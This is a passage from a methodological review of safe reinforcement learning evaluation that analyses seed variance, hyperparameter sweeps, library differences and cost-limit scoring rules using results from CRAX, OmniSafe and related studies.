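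On Walker Pathway, the returns of PPO-Lagrangian and PID-Lagrangian differed by 64% of their average. With ten seeds per method, ordinary seed noise would rarely produce a gap that large, even with a standard deviation of 42%. A difference in the code may be responsible, unless several PID-Lagrangian runs happened to fail completely.

On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% at 20 seeds, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the agent occasionally failing to learn a useful policy. Such failures are easy to miss in a small sample. Suppose that four runs in five end with a return near 50 and the fifth ends near zero, so the true mean is about 40. Three seeds have a 51% chance of including no failed run, which would give a mean near 50 and a very narrow interval that excludes the true mean. With ten seeds, the chance of seeing no failure is 11%.

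This seems to have happened on Reacher Reach and Point Push, where the interval was narrower at three seeds than at twenty. For the same spread, the formula makes the interval about five times as wide at three seeds as at twenty, so the first three runs must have had less than a fifth of the spread of all twenty. For one algorithm with normally distributed results, the chance of this is about 3.5%. It should be far lower for an average over eight algorithms if their runs are independent. A better explanation is occasional extreme runs, which a researcher who stopped after three seeds would not have seen.

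### Testing one published comparison

On PointCircle1 with a cost limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues report a return of 41.80 ± 10.25 for the gradient update and 46.10 ± 0.96 for the PID rule, with ten seeds each. The PID rule looks about 10% better. Welch's t-test divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}=\frac{46.10-41.80}{\sqrt{0.96^2/10+10.25^2/10}}\approx 1.3.$$

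The p-value is about 0.2, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.0 to 11.6. The data are therefore compatible with either a large advantage or a small disadvantage for the PID rule.

This doesn't show that the two rules are equally good, because ten seeds would probably miss a real difference of this size. The probability of detecting a real difference is called the power of a test, and here it is only about 20%. The number of seeds per method needed for 80% power is approximately

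$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{\Delta^2}=\frac{7.85\times 106}{4.3^2}\approx 45,$$

where Δ is the difference to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power.

Each run took Spoor and colleagues about 23 CPU core-hours, so their 20 runs for this comparison took about 460. Running 45 seeds for each of the two methods would take about 2,070 core-hours, or more than five days on a 16-core machine. If all 16 of their comparisons needed 45 seeds per method, the total would be about 33,000 core-hours, more than half of what their entire study of 2,480 runs used.

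Nearly all the uncertainty in this case comes from the gradient update, whose standard deviation is ten times that of PID. Keeping the ten existing PID runs and increasing the gradient update to about 46 runs would give roughly the same statistical power as 45 runs of each, with less compute. This would take only 36 new runs, or about 830 core-hours.

The figure of 45 seeds is uncertain because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from ten runs. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation for the gradient update could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 19, and the required number of seeds anywhere from about 20 to 150. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs because of this problem. In one of their examples, a low estimate from five pilot runs would lead a researcher to choose 7 seeds when 17 are needed.

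It's also unclear what the ± measures. Spoor and colleagues say their main results are averages over ten seeds with standard deviations, but a caption in the supplement refers to standard deviations over the last 5% of training. If the ± includes fluctuations within each run, the calculation doesn't measure seed variance alone.

Finally, the mean may not be the best thing to compare. Nine runs with a return of 45 and one with 12.6 would give 41.76 ± 10.25, almost the same as the reported result. The two rules would then be almost equally good in a typical run, and the important question would be how often the gradient update fails. Spoor and colleagues don't report individual runs, so we can't tell whether this happened.

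Running more seeds can resolve an inconclusive comparison when the difference is large enough. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah and got a p-value of 0.1 with five seeds each. They calculated that five seeds gave a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one they observed, and that ten seeds would reduce this to 19%. With ten seeds, the p-value was 0.0037.

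Testing many tasks creates the opposite risk, finding a difference where none exists. Across 16 independent comparisons with no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 56%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the threshold would become 0.003, which would take still more seeds to reach.

Faster simulation makes these sample sizes more realistic. Tomilin and colleagues report that 500 million steps of PPO on Reacher Reach take 13 minutes on one H100 GPU, so 90 runs would take about 20 hours. Tetteh and Fleming, however, needed about 19 hours for one run of PPO-Lagrangian on one of Safety-Gymnasium's racing tasks. At that speed, 90 runs would take more than two months on one GPU.

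### Seed noise in hyperparameter sweeps

A sweep divides a limited number of runs among many settings, so each setting usually gets fewer seeds than the main results. CRAX used three seeds per setting in its sweep and ten in its main results. The table compares the returns of five methods on level 1 of Reacher Reach, with the same base settings and number of training steps. FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy.

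| Method | Three seeds (sweep) | Ten seeds (main results) |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| FOCOPS | 120.7 | 149.4 |
| Sauté | 24.8 | 176.6 |

P3O's return differs by a factor of three, and Sauté moves from last place to first. PID-Lagrangian is ahead of PPO-Lagrangian with three seeds but behind it with ten. Tomilin and colleagues do not explain these differences.

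All five methods scored higher in the main results, so seeds may not be the only cause of the difference. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all five would move in the same direction one time in 16. This agreement could still be due to chance, especially if the methods used the same seeds and therefore saw similar target positions and hazards.

Another possible cause is how the runs were scored. Tomilin and colleagues describe the main results as averages over 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but they write in the appendix with the sweep that reported scores come from training episodes. During training, PPO adds randomness to its actions. On Reacher Reach, the arm earns a bonus only while it is very close to the target, so this randomness could reduce its return considerably. If actions were less random during evaluation, all methods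 would score higher on this task.

The other two tasks in the sweep don't show the same pattern. On Point Goal, each of the five methods has three-seed and ten-seed returns within about 1 of each other. On Point Push, FOCOPS and Sauté scored higher with ten seeds than with three, the two Lagrangian methods scored lower, and P3O hardly changed.

Whatever its cause, this gap makes the sweep hard to interpret. Tomilin and colleagues state that the safety-specific settings change return by at most a factor of about 2.5, citing the starting penalty of P3O on Reacher Reach, where returns ranged from 31.4 to 76.5. But the configuration that scored 31.4 in the sweep scored 98.6 in the main results. The apparent effect of the hyperparameter is therefore smaller than the unexplained difference between two measurements of the same configuration.

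Even if a hyperparameter had no effect, results would differ between settings by chance. With three seeds per setting, the gap between the best and worst settings would average about one standard deviation of the individual runs in a sweep of three settings, and about 1.3 in a sweep of five. On Point Push, where the standard deviation is roughly 42% of the mean, chance alone should therefore produce average gaps of about 41% and 56% of the mean.

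The actual gaps on Point Push were close to these values. PPO-Lagrangian's returns at three multiplier learning rates ranged from 23.7 to 39.4, a gap of 49% of their mean. PID-Lagrangian's returns at five combinations of gains ranged from 20.8 to 38.2, a gap of 53%. The estimate is rough, because the 42% is an average over algorithms and over reward and cost. But it means that neither sweep is good evidence about whether the multiplier settings matter on this task.

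Choosing the best setting from a noisy sweep also makes a method look better than it is. If five settings are equally good and each has three seeds with a standard deviation of 42%, the measured return of the top-scoring setting will on average be about 28% above its true value. A fair comparison should rerun the chosen setting on fresh seeds and report the new score, which removes this bias.

### Reruns with the same seeds

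In September 2026, Tetteh and Fleming reported that two independent sets of runs with the same configuration and the same five seeds gave different results, although runs with the same code, settings and seed should in principle match exactly. The runs were on FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car drives around a walled track with 200 barriers. They used PPO-Lagrangian with an extra reward from a model that scores how safe the camera image looks. The table shows the average cost over the last ten of 50 training epochs, with a limit of 25.

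| Seed | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.1 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| 456 | 32.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
| Mean | 22.5 | 17.9 |

Seed 456 had the highest cost in the first set and the lowest in the second. The correlation between the two columns is slightly negative, so a seed's result in one set would not have helped predict its result in the other, although five pairs are too few for a reliable estimate. The difference between the two means is about what we would expect from two sets of five different seeds.

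Tetteh and Fleming don't identify the cause, but one possibility is rounding. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can affect the last digits of the result. Their runs used a shared cluster with several GPU models, and different models may add the numbers in different orders. A tiny change in one action can then determine whether the car hits a barrier, which changes the training data and every later update.

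None of the evaluated policies completed even the first of FormulaOne's seven stages. A policy that barely moves has a low cost there, so part of the variation in cost may reflect how far the cars drove. But Tetteh and Fleming saw similar variation on MetaDrive, where they measured the share of episodes with a cost above 100, four times the limit. Two sets of runs with the same effective configuration differed by 7 to 8 percentage points at each of three difficulty levels, and by 11.5 points at the hardest level on the four seeds the sets shared. Their main positive result is a 12.2-point reduction at that level, so they treat the direction of the effect as detectable but its size as imprecise.

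The term "seed variance" is useful, but it covers all the randomness between runs, including some that the seed doesn't control. Publishing a list of seeds therefore doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce a result. Comparisons that match two methods seed by seed are also weaker, since much of the variation may not depend on the seed.

Results can be more stable when agents don't explore. O3SRL, an algorithm for offline safe reinforcement learning, gave similar results with three and six seeds. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, so early luck can't change the data a run learns from. We can infer little from this about PPO-Lagrangian, which collects its own data.

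### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed statistics for benchmarks that have many tasks but only a few runs on each. They recommended the interquartile mean. To compute it for a whole benchmark, a researcher puts the scores from all tasks on a common scale, pools them across runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

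Suppose eight runs score 10, 42, 44, 45, 46, 47, 48 and 50. The ordinary mean is 41.5, which is lower than all but one of the scores. The interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle four scores, is 45.5. It is less sensitive to a single failed run than the ordinary mean and uses more of the data than the median.

Agarwal and colleagues combine it with bootstrap confidence intervals. The bootstrap treats the available runs as a stand-in for all possible runs. A program draws a new sample of the same size from them, with repeats allowed, and computes the statistic. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the computed values. In the stratified version they recommend, the program resamples each task's runs separately, so every task keeps its original number of runs.

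The bootstrap works badly for a few runs on a single task, even though it doesn't assume a normal distribution. The three runs from the first section had costs of 24.9, 25.5 and 26.1. A bootstrap sample draws three values from these with replacement. It contains only the lowest value 1 in 27 times (3.7%), and only the highest equally often, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. With three runs, the interval therefore always extends from the lowest run to the highest, here 24.9 to 26.1, while the t formula gives about 24.0 to 27.0. If the distribution is symmetric, the nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

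Colas and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared one algorithm with itself. With five runs per group, the bootstrap reported a false difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's t-test. This is consistent with the advice of Agarwal and colleagues, who pool scores across a benchmark, so that eight tasks with three runs each provide 24 scores. The resulting interval describes average performance on the benchmark and can't show which method is better on a particular task.

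Permutation tests also avoid assumptions about the distribution, by calculating how often a random regrouping of the same runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the p-value of a one-sided test cannot be below 0.05. In one such comparison on FormulaOne, Tetteh and Fleming found that an addition to their method reduced average cost from 40.2 to 30.5, but the p-value was 0.30 because cost fell on two seeds and rose on the third.

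The interquartile mean has a serious drawback for safety because it discards the runs in which a method fails. If nine runs have a cost of zero and one has a cost of 900, the mean is 90, far above a limit of 25, but the interquartile mean is zero. It is a sensible summary of return, but readers also need to see the worst runs to judge cost.

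## Training settings and code outside the safety mechanism

PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to PPO that sets the weight on cost, but PPO's ordinary settings determine how well the agent learns from the resulting objective. On some tasks, these settings affect the final return much more than anything in the safety mechanism does.

### The CRAX sweep of shared settings

The best evidence comes from CRAX, in which Tomilin and colleagues varied five settings unrelated to safety: the learning rate, the discount factor, PPO's clip range, the weight of an entropy bonus, and a smoothing parameter for advantage estimates. They changed one setting at a time on level 1 of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. The table shows returns on Point Push. FOCOPS has no entry for the clip range because it doesn't use clipping.

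| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base settings | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip range 0.2 instead of 0.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 66.7 | – |
| Clip range 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | – |
| Entropy weight 0 instead of 0.005 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Entropy weight 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
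| Learning rate 0.001 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| Discount factor 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 43.2 |
| Discount factor 0.995 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 23.4 | 48.0 |

Cost stayed between 21.1 and 26.4 in all of these runs, against a limit of 25. Lowering the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 moved PPO-Lagrangian's return from half of FOCOPS's to 60% above it, while its cost barely changed (24.6 and 24.9).

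Chance is an unlikely explanation for the jump, even with only three seeds on a task as noisy as Point Push, because the same jump appears in all three methods that use clipping and most of it is already present at a clip range of 0.2. At a clip range of 0.1, the three methods are within one point of each other. They set the cost penalty in three different ways, so on this task that choice made almost no difference once PPO was learning well.

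In the main CRAX results, which used a clip range of 0.3, unconstrained PPO had a return of 64.5 on Point Push at a cost of 228. PPO-Lagrangian with a clip range of 0.1 reached a return of 81.2 while staying within the cost limit. The best constrained policy can't have a higher return than the best unconstrained one, so unconstrained PPO must have been well short of the achievable return. At the base settings, PPO itself probably limited the return more than the constraint did.

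The effect was smaller on the other two tasks. On Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from 38.0 to 108.7 with a clip range of 0.1 and to 117.3 with an entropy weight of 0.02, compared with 112.9 for FOCOPS at the base settings. On Point Goal, the lower clip range raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 33.9 to 37.2, compared with 36.8 for FOCOPS.

In the main results, FOCOPS had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on all three tasks. If we compare each method's best result from the shared sweep, the two are nearly equal on Point Goal (37.2 for PPO-Lagrangian and 37.4 for FOCOPS) and Reacher Reach (117.3 and 116.8), and PPO-Lagrangian leads on Point Push (81.2 and 53.5). In the safety-specific sweep, which ran for 500 million steps, lowering one of the settings that control how far FOCOPS moves the policy also raised its return on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2. These are the best of several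 noisy results, so they cast doubt on the original ranking but don't establish a new one.

The base settings came from Brax, an open-source physics simulator with its own PPO code. Tomilin and colleagues point out that Brax's developers tuned these settings for unconstrained locomotion. They also report the Point Push reversal, but they kept the base settings for their main results. The CRAX sweeps of multiplier learning rates and PID gains also used a clip range of 0.3, so we don't know how much the learning rates and gains matter at 0.1.

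### What the clip range and entropy bonus do

In CRAX, PPO takes 192 gradient steps on each batch of data (six passes over 32 minibatches), and the clip range limits how far they can move the policy. For each action, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the batch was collected, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

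where ε is the clip range. Suppose an action had a probability of 20% and turned out well. With ε = 0.3, the objective keeps improving until the probability reaches 26%. With ε = 0.1, the gain stops at 22%. A lower clip range therefore makes the policy change less per batch, and PPO has to see more data before it commits to a behaviour.

The entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the objective, multiplied by a small weight. Doubling the standard deviation of a normally distributed action raises the entropy by about 0.69, which at a weight of 0.02 adds about 0.014 to the objective for each actuator. A typical normalised advantage is much larger, at about 1, but advantages tend to average out when the agent has no clear reason to prefer one action. The bonus always favours more randomness, so it keeps the agent trying different actions for longer.

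Both changes could help on Point Push for the same reason. The agent has to find the block, get behind it and push it to the goal, and early attempts often run into hazards. As λ rises, the easiest way to reduce cost is to stop moving. A policy that changes quickly and has little randomness may settle into this behaviour before it has learned to push the block, and then collect no more data about pushing.

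This explanation is plausible, but Tomilin and colleagues didn't test it, and one of their results doesn't fit it well. Doubling the learning rate should make the policy change faster, yet it doubled PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push. The critics may have learned faster too, and their better predictions of reward and cost could have outweighed the harm from faster policy changes. No run combined the improvements, so it's unknown whether they add up.

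### How unequal tuning favours new methods

Researchers usually spend weeks getting a new method to work on the benchmark, but often run the baseline with its default settings. On Point Push, P3O has a return of 82.1 and PPO-Lagrangian 81.2 when both use a clip range of 0.1, but PPO-Lagrangian's return is only 25.3 at the default clip range. If P3O were the new method and only its clip range had been tuned, its return would be more than three times the baseline's, and the gap would seem to come from how it handles the constraint.

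Even when every method uses the same settings, the choice of settings can change which method earns more reward. On Point Push, FOCOPS earns eleven times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian when neither has an entropy bonus, but PPO-Lagrangian earns more than twice as much as FOCOPS when both use an entropy bonus weight of 0.02.

The number of settings tried matters too, because the top score in a noisy sweep overstates a method's performance. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call this maximisation bias. If Ḡ_h is the measured average return of setting h, then

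$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_h \bar G_h\Big]\;\ge\;\max_h \mathbb{E}\big[\bar G_h\big].$$

The gap grows with the number of settings tried. It was about 28% for the best of five equally good settings, and would be about 55% for the best of 50, with three seeds per setting and as much noise as on Point Push. A new method tuned over 50 settings would therefore appear to beat an equally good baseline tuned over five by about 20%, and a baseline run with only one setting by about 55%.

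The bias can also work against a new method. Patterson and colleagues note that overstating a baseline's performance sets the standard too high and may lead researchers to discard useful ideas.

### Making the comparison fair

Each method should get the same tuning budget, but Patterson and colleagues warn that equal effort is hard to ensure. PPO-Lagrangian has one multiplier learning rate, while PID-Lagrangian has three gains, so trying five values of each gives 5 settings for the first method and 125 for the second. Running the full grid for both gives PID-Lagrangian 25 times as many chances of a lucky result, but limiting both to five settings barely covers its three gains. A paper should therefore at least state how many runs each method received and which ranges it searched.

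When the best hyperparameter value is at the end of the range searched, Patterson and colleagues advise extending the range, since the true optimum may lie outside it. In the CRAX sweep, 0.1 was the lowest clip range tried and the best on all three tasks for every method that uses clipping, so an even lower value might do better.

Rerunning the chosen setting on fresh seeds, ideally many more than the sweep used, removes the maximisation bias from the reported score. Patterson and colleagues consider this two-stage procedure much better than tuning by hand or reporting the sweep's own scores, but they note that it discards all the sweep's runs and ignores the uncertainty about which setting is best. If the sweep used 10 runs per setting and the test uses 100, the final confidence interval will be narrow and will describe the chosen setting accurately. However, another setting may be better,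 so the procedure tends to underestimate what the method can achieve.

They suggest repeating the entire procedure with new seeds, perhaps 100 times, and reporting the mean and spread of the results. For one method on one task, a sweep like the one in CRAX has 11 settings with three seeds each, or 33 runs of 300 million steps. The sweep would take about four hours on an H100 GPU at the speed of unconstrained PPO on Reacher Reach. A hundred repetitions would take about 18 days, not counting final tests. This is feasible for a couple of methods but not for a full benchmark.

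A different approach is to measure how much tuning a method needs. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, first put the scores from different environments on a common scale. If p(e, h) is the average return over training in environment e with setting h, and p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results in that environment, the normalised score is

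$$\Gamma(e,h)=\frac{p(e,h)-p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e)-p_5(e)}.$$

They then define the sensitivity of a method as

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\max_h\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h),$$

where the sums run over the set of environments 𝓔. The first term is the average score when each environment has its own best setting, and the second is the score of the best single setting for all of them. If Φ is close to zero, one good choice of settings works everywhere.

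In the CRAX results, PPO-Lagrangian's return depends heavily on the clip range, but 0.1 was the best of the three values on all three tasks. Applying the formula to the clip range alone, using final returns, therefore gives Φ = 0. PPO-Lagrangian would need a better default clip range, not a separate one for each task. Φ ignores cost, so a version for safe reinforcement learning would need a rule for settings that exceed the cost limit.

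Adkins and colleagues tested their sensitivity measure on PPO without constraints, comparing the plain algorithm with six variants that normalise advantages, observations or the value critic's targets. Each ran on five robots with 625 combinations of four hyperparameters (two learning rates, the entropy weight and the advantage-smoothing parameter) and 200 seeds per combination, for 4.3 million runs in total. All three ways of normalising advantages raised the best achievable score but also raised sensitivity, and for two of them sensitivity rose more than the score did. No variant clearly improved both the score and the sensitivity.

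They also counted how many of the four settings a researcher has to tune separately for each robot to reach 95% of the best score. The ranking could change with the number of settings tuned, as it did for plain PPO and a variant that divides advantages by the spread of recent returns. A comparison at default settings can therefore disagree with one after full tuning, even if both are correct.

Low hyperparameter sensitivity also reduces the need for tuning, which can be unsafe outside simulation. A robot that learns in the real world could damage its surroundings in every tuning run. Patterson and colleagues distinguish between measuring a method's best possible performance and simulating its deployment, where exploratory actions may be unsafe. For deployment, a method that works with one hyperparameter configuration is preferable to one that scores slightly higher after 30 tuning runs.

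### Differences between code libraries

Two libraries can implement PPO-Lagrangian correctly and still train different agents, because the algorithm's description leaves many details unspecified. A researcher who uses a baseline from Safety Starter Agents, OmniSafe or SafePO also adopts that library's defaults.

SafePO has separate switches for normalising observations, rewards and costs. Its developers found that normalising observations consistently improved results, while normalising rewards sometimes made them worse, particularly on HopperVelocity and Walker2dVelocity. The example in their documentation normalises only the observations. Dividing rewards by their running spread also changes the units of λ during training, so the appropriate value of λ keeps changing. Normalising costs is riskier because the limit of 25 applies to raw costs, so the code must keep the raw values for updating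 λ.

The handling of advantages has a similar effect. Suppose the reward advantages in a batch have a standard deviation of σ_R and the cost advantages one of σ_C. A library that divides each by its own standard deviation before combining them trains on

$$\frac{A_R}{\sigma_R}-\lambda\frac{A_C}{\sigma_C}=\frac{1}{\sigma_R}\Big(A_R-\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}\,A_C\Big).$$

With σ_R = 2 and σ_C = 0.2, a λ of 1 in this library has the same effect as a λ of 10 in one that combines the raw advantages. With the same starting value and multiplier learning rate, an agent trained with this library would then become cautious ten times as quickly. The ratio σ_R/σ_C also changes during training. If unsafe steps become rare, σ_C shrinks and each remaining violation gets more weight.

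Network sizes also differ. SafePO uses 64 units per hidden layer for most robots and 256 for Ant and Doggo. The policy network in CRAX has four layers of 32 units, and each of its critics has five layers of 256. *Safety First*, a study by Bradie, Haas and other students at Carleton College, explains that OmniSafe's PPO stops updating on a batch when the KL divergence between the new and old policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, exceeds a threshold (0.02 by default). This check limits policy changes in addition to clipping, so changing the clip range may have less effect than in code without the check.

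The number of environment steps per update varies the most, even within one library. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps for their simpler robots when they introduced Safety Gym. Spoor and colleagues used 20,000 with OmniSafe, while Bradie and colleagues used 1,024 in many of their runs with the same library. A batch of 1,024 steps contains about one episode, so if episodic costs have a standard deviation of 30, the cost estimate that updates λ is typically off by 30. With a batch of 30 episodes, it is typically off by 5 or 6.

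Smaller batches also let the multiplier λ change faster. Both groups used OmniSafe's default multiplier learning rate of 0.035, and Adam changes λ by at most roughly that amount per update. Over 20,000 steps, λ can therefore change by up to about 0.035 with the larger batches and 0.68 with the smaller ones.

### The Ant Velocity cross-check

Tomilin and colleagues directly tested how much the implementation matters. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on Ant Velocity, where the speed limit is 2.62 metres per second. One set of runs used OmniSafe's default settings on Safety-Gymnasium, and the other used their own code on CRAX. Both sets used ten seeds, 2 million steps and a cost limit of 25. To put returns on the same scale, they switched off CRAX's reward scaling and set its episode length to 1,000 steps.

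Both versions ended with a return close to 3,000 and a cost oscillating around 25. However, CRAX reached its plateau after about 1.0 million steps and OmniSafe after about 1.9 million. CRAX also exceeded the cost limit by less during training. A researcher who stopped training at 1 million steps would have concluded that the CRAX version was better, though both implement PPO-Lagrangian.

The early returns were also far apart, at about −175 for OmniSafe and −10 for CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this gap to how the code handles actions. The task penalises large motor commands. CRAX squashes each command into the allowed range before the simulator calculates the penalty. OmniSafe passes on the raw command, so the simulator penalises its full size even though the motor can't carry it out. The gap closed as both policies learned.

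The agreement at the end is weaker than it looks, because a plateau at 1.9 million steps in a run of 2 million leaves only the last 5% of training to confirm that learning has stopped. Spoor and colleagues trained on the same Safety-Gymnasium task with OmniSafe for 35 million steps and reached a return of 3,387, with a slightly higher cost of 27.8. They also used gradient-ratio scaling and a different starting λ, so longer training may not be the only reason for their higher return.

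The test also can't separate the effect of the code from that of the simulator. The two simulators calculate contacts between the robot's feet and the ground differently, and the two versions of PPO have different network sizes and optimiser settings. Any of these could account for the difference in learning speed. Running both versions of PPO-Lagrangian on the same simulator would show how much of that difference comes from the code.

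## How scoring rules turn noise into rankings

Safe reinforcement learning papers often count a method as safe on a task if its mean cost over seeds is under the limit, then rank the safe method with the highest mean return first. Spoor and colleagues highlight the winner on each task, and Tomilin and colleagues count each method's wins and safe tasks. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which studies offline methods, divides cost by the limit, treats a result of at most 1 as safe, and compares methods by their number of safe tasks out of 15.

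The rule disqualifies any policy over the limit, however small the excess, as the definition of the constrained problem does. But the definition applies to a policy's true expected cost, and a results table contains only an estimate of it from a few runs.

### A label close to a coin toss

Noise in the estimate doesn't affect a method's label when its cost is far from the limit. But when the constraint binds, a Lagrangian method brings its true mean cost close to the limit, so seed noise largely determines whether the measured mean falls above or below it.

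Suppose the final cost of a run is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the average of n runs exceeds the limit d is then

$$P(\bar C>d)=\Phi\Big(\frac{\sqrt n\,(\mu-d)}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

On PointButton1 with a cost limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues report a cost of 24.85 ± 8.39 for the PID rule over ten seeds. The gradient update had a slightly higher return (5.59 against 5.41), but its cost of 26.73 was over the limit, so PID counts as safe and wins. If the PID figures were the true mean and standard deviation, the mean cost would exceed 25 about 49% of the time with three seeds, 48% with ten and 43% with 100. Reducing this probability to 5% would take about 8,500 seeds, which is more than three times the computing time of their whole study.

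More seeds make the estimate more precise, but they barely help because the rule depends on which side of the limit the mean falls, and the true mean is only 0.15 below it.

The errors don't reliably cancel across a benchmark either. Suppose two identical methods both have a true mean cost of 25 on each of eight tasks, and each has a 50% chance of being safe on any task. About 21% of the time, one method will be safe on at least three more tasks than the other.

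A researcher can avoid this roughly even chance of failing by training with a stricter limit than the one used for scoring. With a true mean cost of 20 and the same standard deviation, a ten-seed mean would exceed 25 only 3% of the time, although 28% of individual runs still would. The stricter limit also lowers return. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit by 10 lowered return by much more than loosening it by 10 raised it.

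### Wins and safe percentages in CRAX

The table shows the number of wins and the percentage of safe tasks for each method in CRAX, with eight tasks per level. CRPO takes steps that improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit, and steps that reduce cost when it isn't. PPOCost is PPO with the cost subtracted from the reward at a fixed weight of 1.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
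|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 wins, 88% safe | 0 wins, 100% safe | 0 wins, 100% safe |
| PID-Lagrangian | 0 wins, 100% safe | 0 wins, 50% safe | 1 win, 88% safe |
| P3O | 2 wins, 62% safe | 3 wins, 75% safe | 3 wins, 75% safe |
| FOCOPS | 1 win, 75% safe | 2 wins, 88% safe | 3 wins, 88% safe |
| CRPO | 1 win, 75% safe | 2 wins, 62% safe | 0 wins, 38% safe |
| PPOCost | 0 wins, 88% safe | 0 wins, 38% safe | 1 win, 25% safe |
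| Sauté | 1 win, 38% safe | 0 wins, 25% safe | 0 wins, 12% safe |
| Unconstrained PPO | 1 win, 25% safe | 1 win, 12% safe | 0 wins, 0% safe |

PPO-Lagrangian looks twice as safe as PID-Lagrangian on level 2, although PID-Lagrangian's four failures have mean costs of 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5, an average of 3% above the limit. PPO-Lagrangian passed three of those tasks with costs of 24.2, 24.4 and 24.9. Sauté failed six tasks on the same level with costs from 60.9 to 279.7, and the table counts each of these failures the same as one of PID-Lagrangian's.

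PID-Lagrangian's small excess may not be only noise. If each of the four labels were a fair coin toss, all four would be failures only one time in 16. The weak integral term in CRAX could keep cost slightly above the limit, as it seemed to do in the gain sweep. Even so, a lasting excess of 3% is a small difference in safety, and a 50-point gap in the safe percentage greatly exaggerates it.

Wins can depend on small differences in cost. On level 1 of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the higher return (37.2 against 34.3), but PPO-Lagrangian won because its cost was 24.9 and FOCOPS's was 25.1. On level 3 of Reacher Reach, CRPO had a return of 140.0 and a cost that rounds to 25.0, but it lost to FOCOPS, which had a return of 125.4.

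The rule also treats an agent that hardly does anything as safe. On level 3 of Spider Lift, five methods had costs of 1.1 to 1.6 and returns of at most 0.1, while unconstrained PPO had a return of 15.6. All five counted as safe, and P3O ranked first with a return of 0.1. *Certified Safety Curation* reports the same problem with CPQ, an offline method that was safe on four tasks but earned almost no reward on three of them.

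### Which policy and which episodes

Spoor and colleagues average cost over the last 5% of training, or about 87 updates, while the main CRAX results describe the final policy. If a method's cost has settled, the two measures should agree. But if cost still swings between 15 and 35, the final policy's cost can be anywhere in that range. Averaging over 87 updates reduces the variation to less than ±1 if each cycle takes 20 updates, but only to about ±7 if it takes 200.

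The averaged figure is more stable, but it doesn't describe any policy that someone could deploy. A mean of 25 over the window can come from policies that all have a cost of 25, or from policies that alternate between 15 and 35.

Researchers can also choose which policy to score. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses periodic ten-episode tests to select one saved policy per seed, then runs that policy for 1,000 new episodes so that a lucky test does not inflate the final score. If the selection favours low cost, however, a method whose cost oscillates will be scored on a policy from the low point of its cycle. That policy is usable, but comparing it with another method's final policy would be unfair.

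Researchers also choose whether to score training episodes or separate evaluation episodes. The multiplier λ responds only to training cost, and evaluation often removes the randomness in PPO's actions, so the reported cost may differ from the one λ kept at 25. If random steering sometimes pushes a robot into hazards, a policy with a training cost of 26 might have an evaluation cost of 20 and count as safe. Tetteh and Fleming used random actions and random traffic in training but deterministic actions and fixed traffic in evaluation, and they warn that training and evaluation results can rank methods differently.

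The paper also does not compare returns, because its return includes the method's own bonus for camera images that look safe. In one run, this bonus could have added as much as about 62 points per 1,000-step episode. When a method adds a term to the reward, papers should report return without that term.

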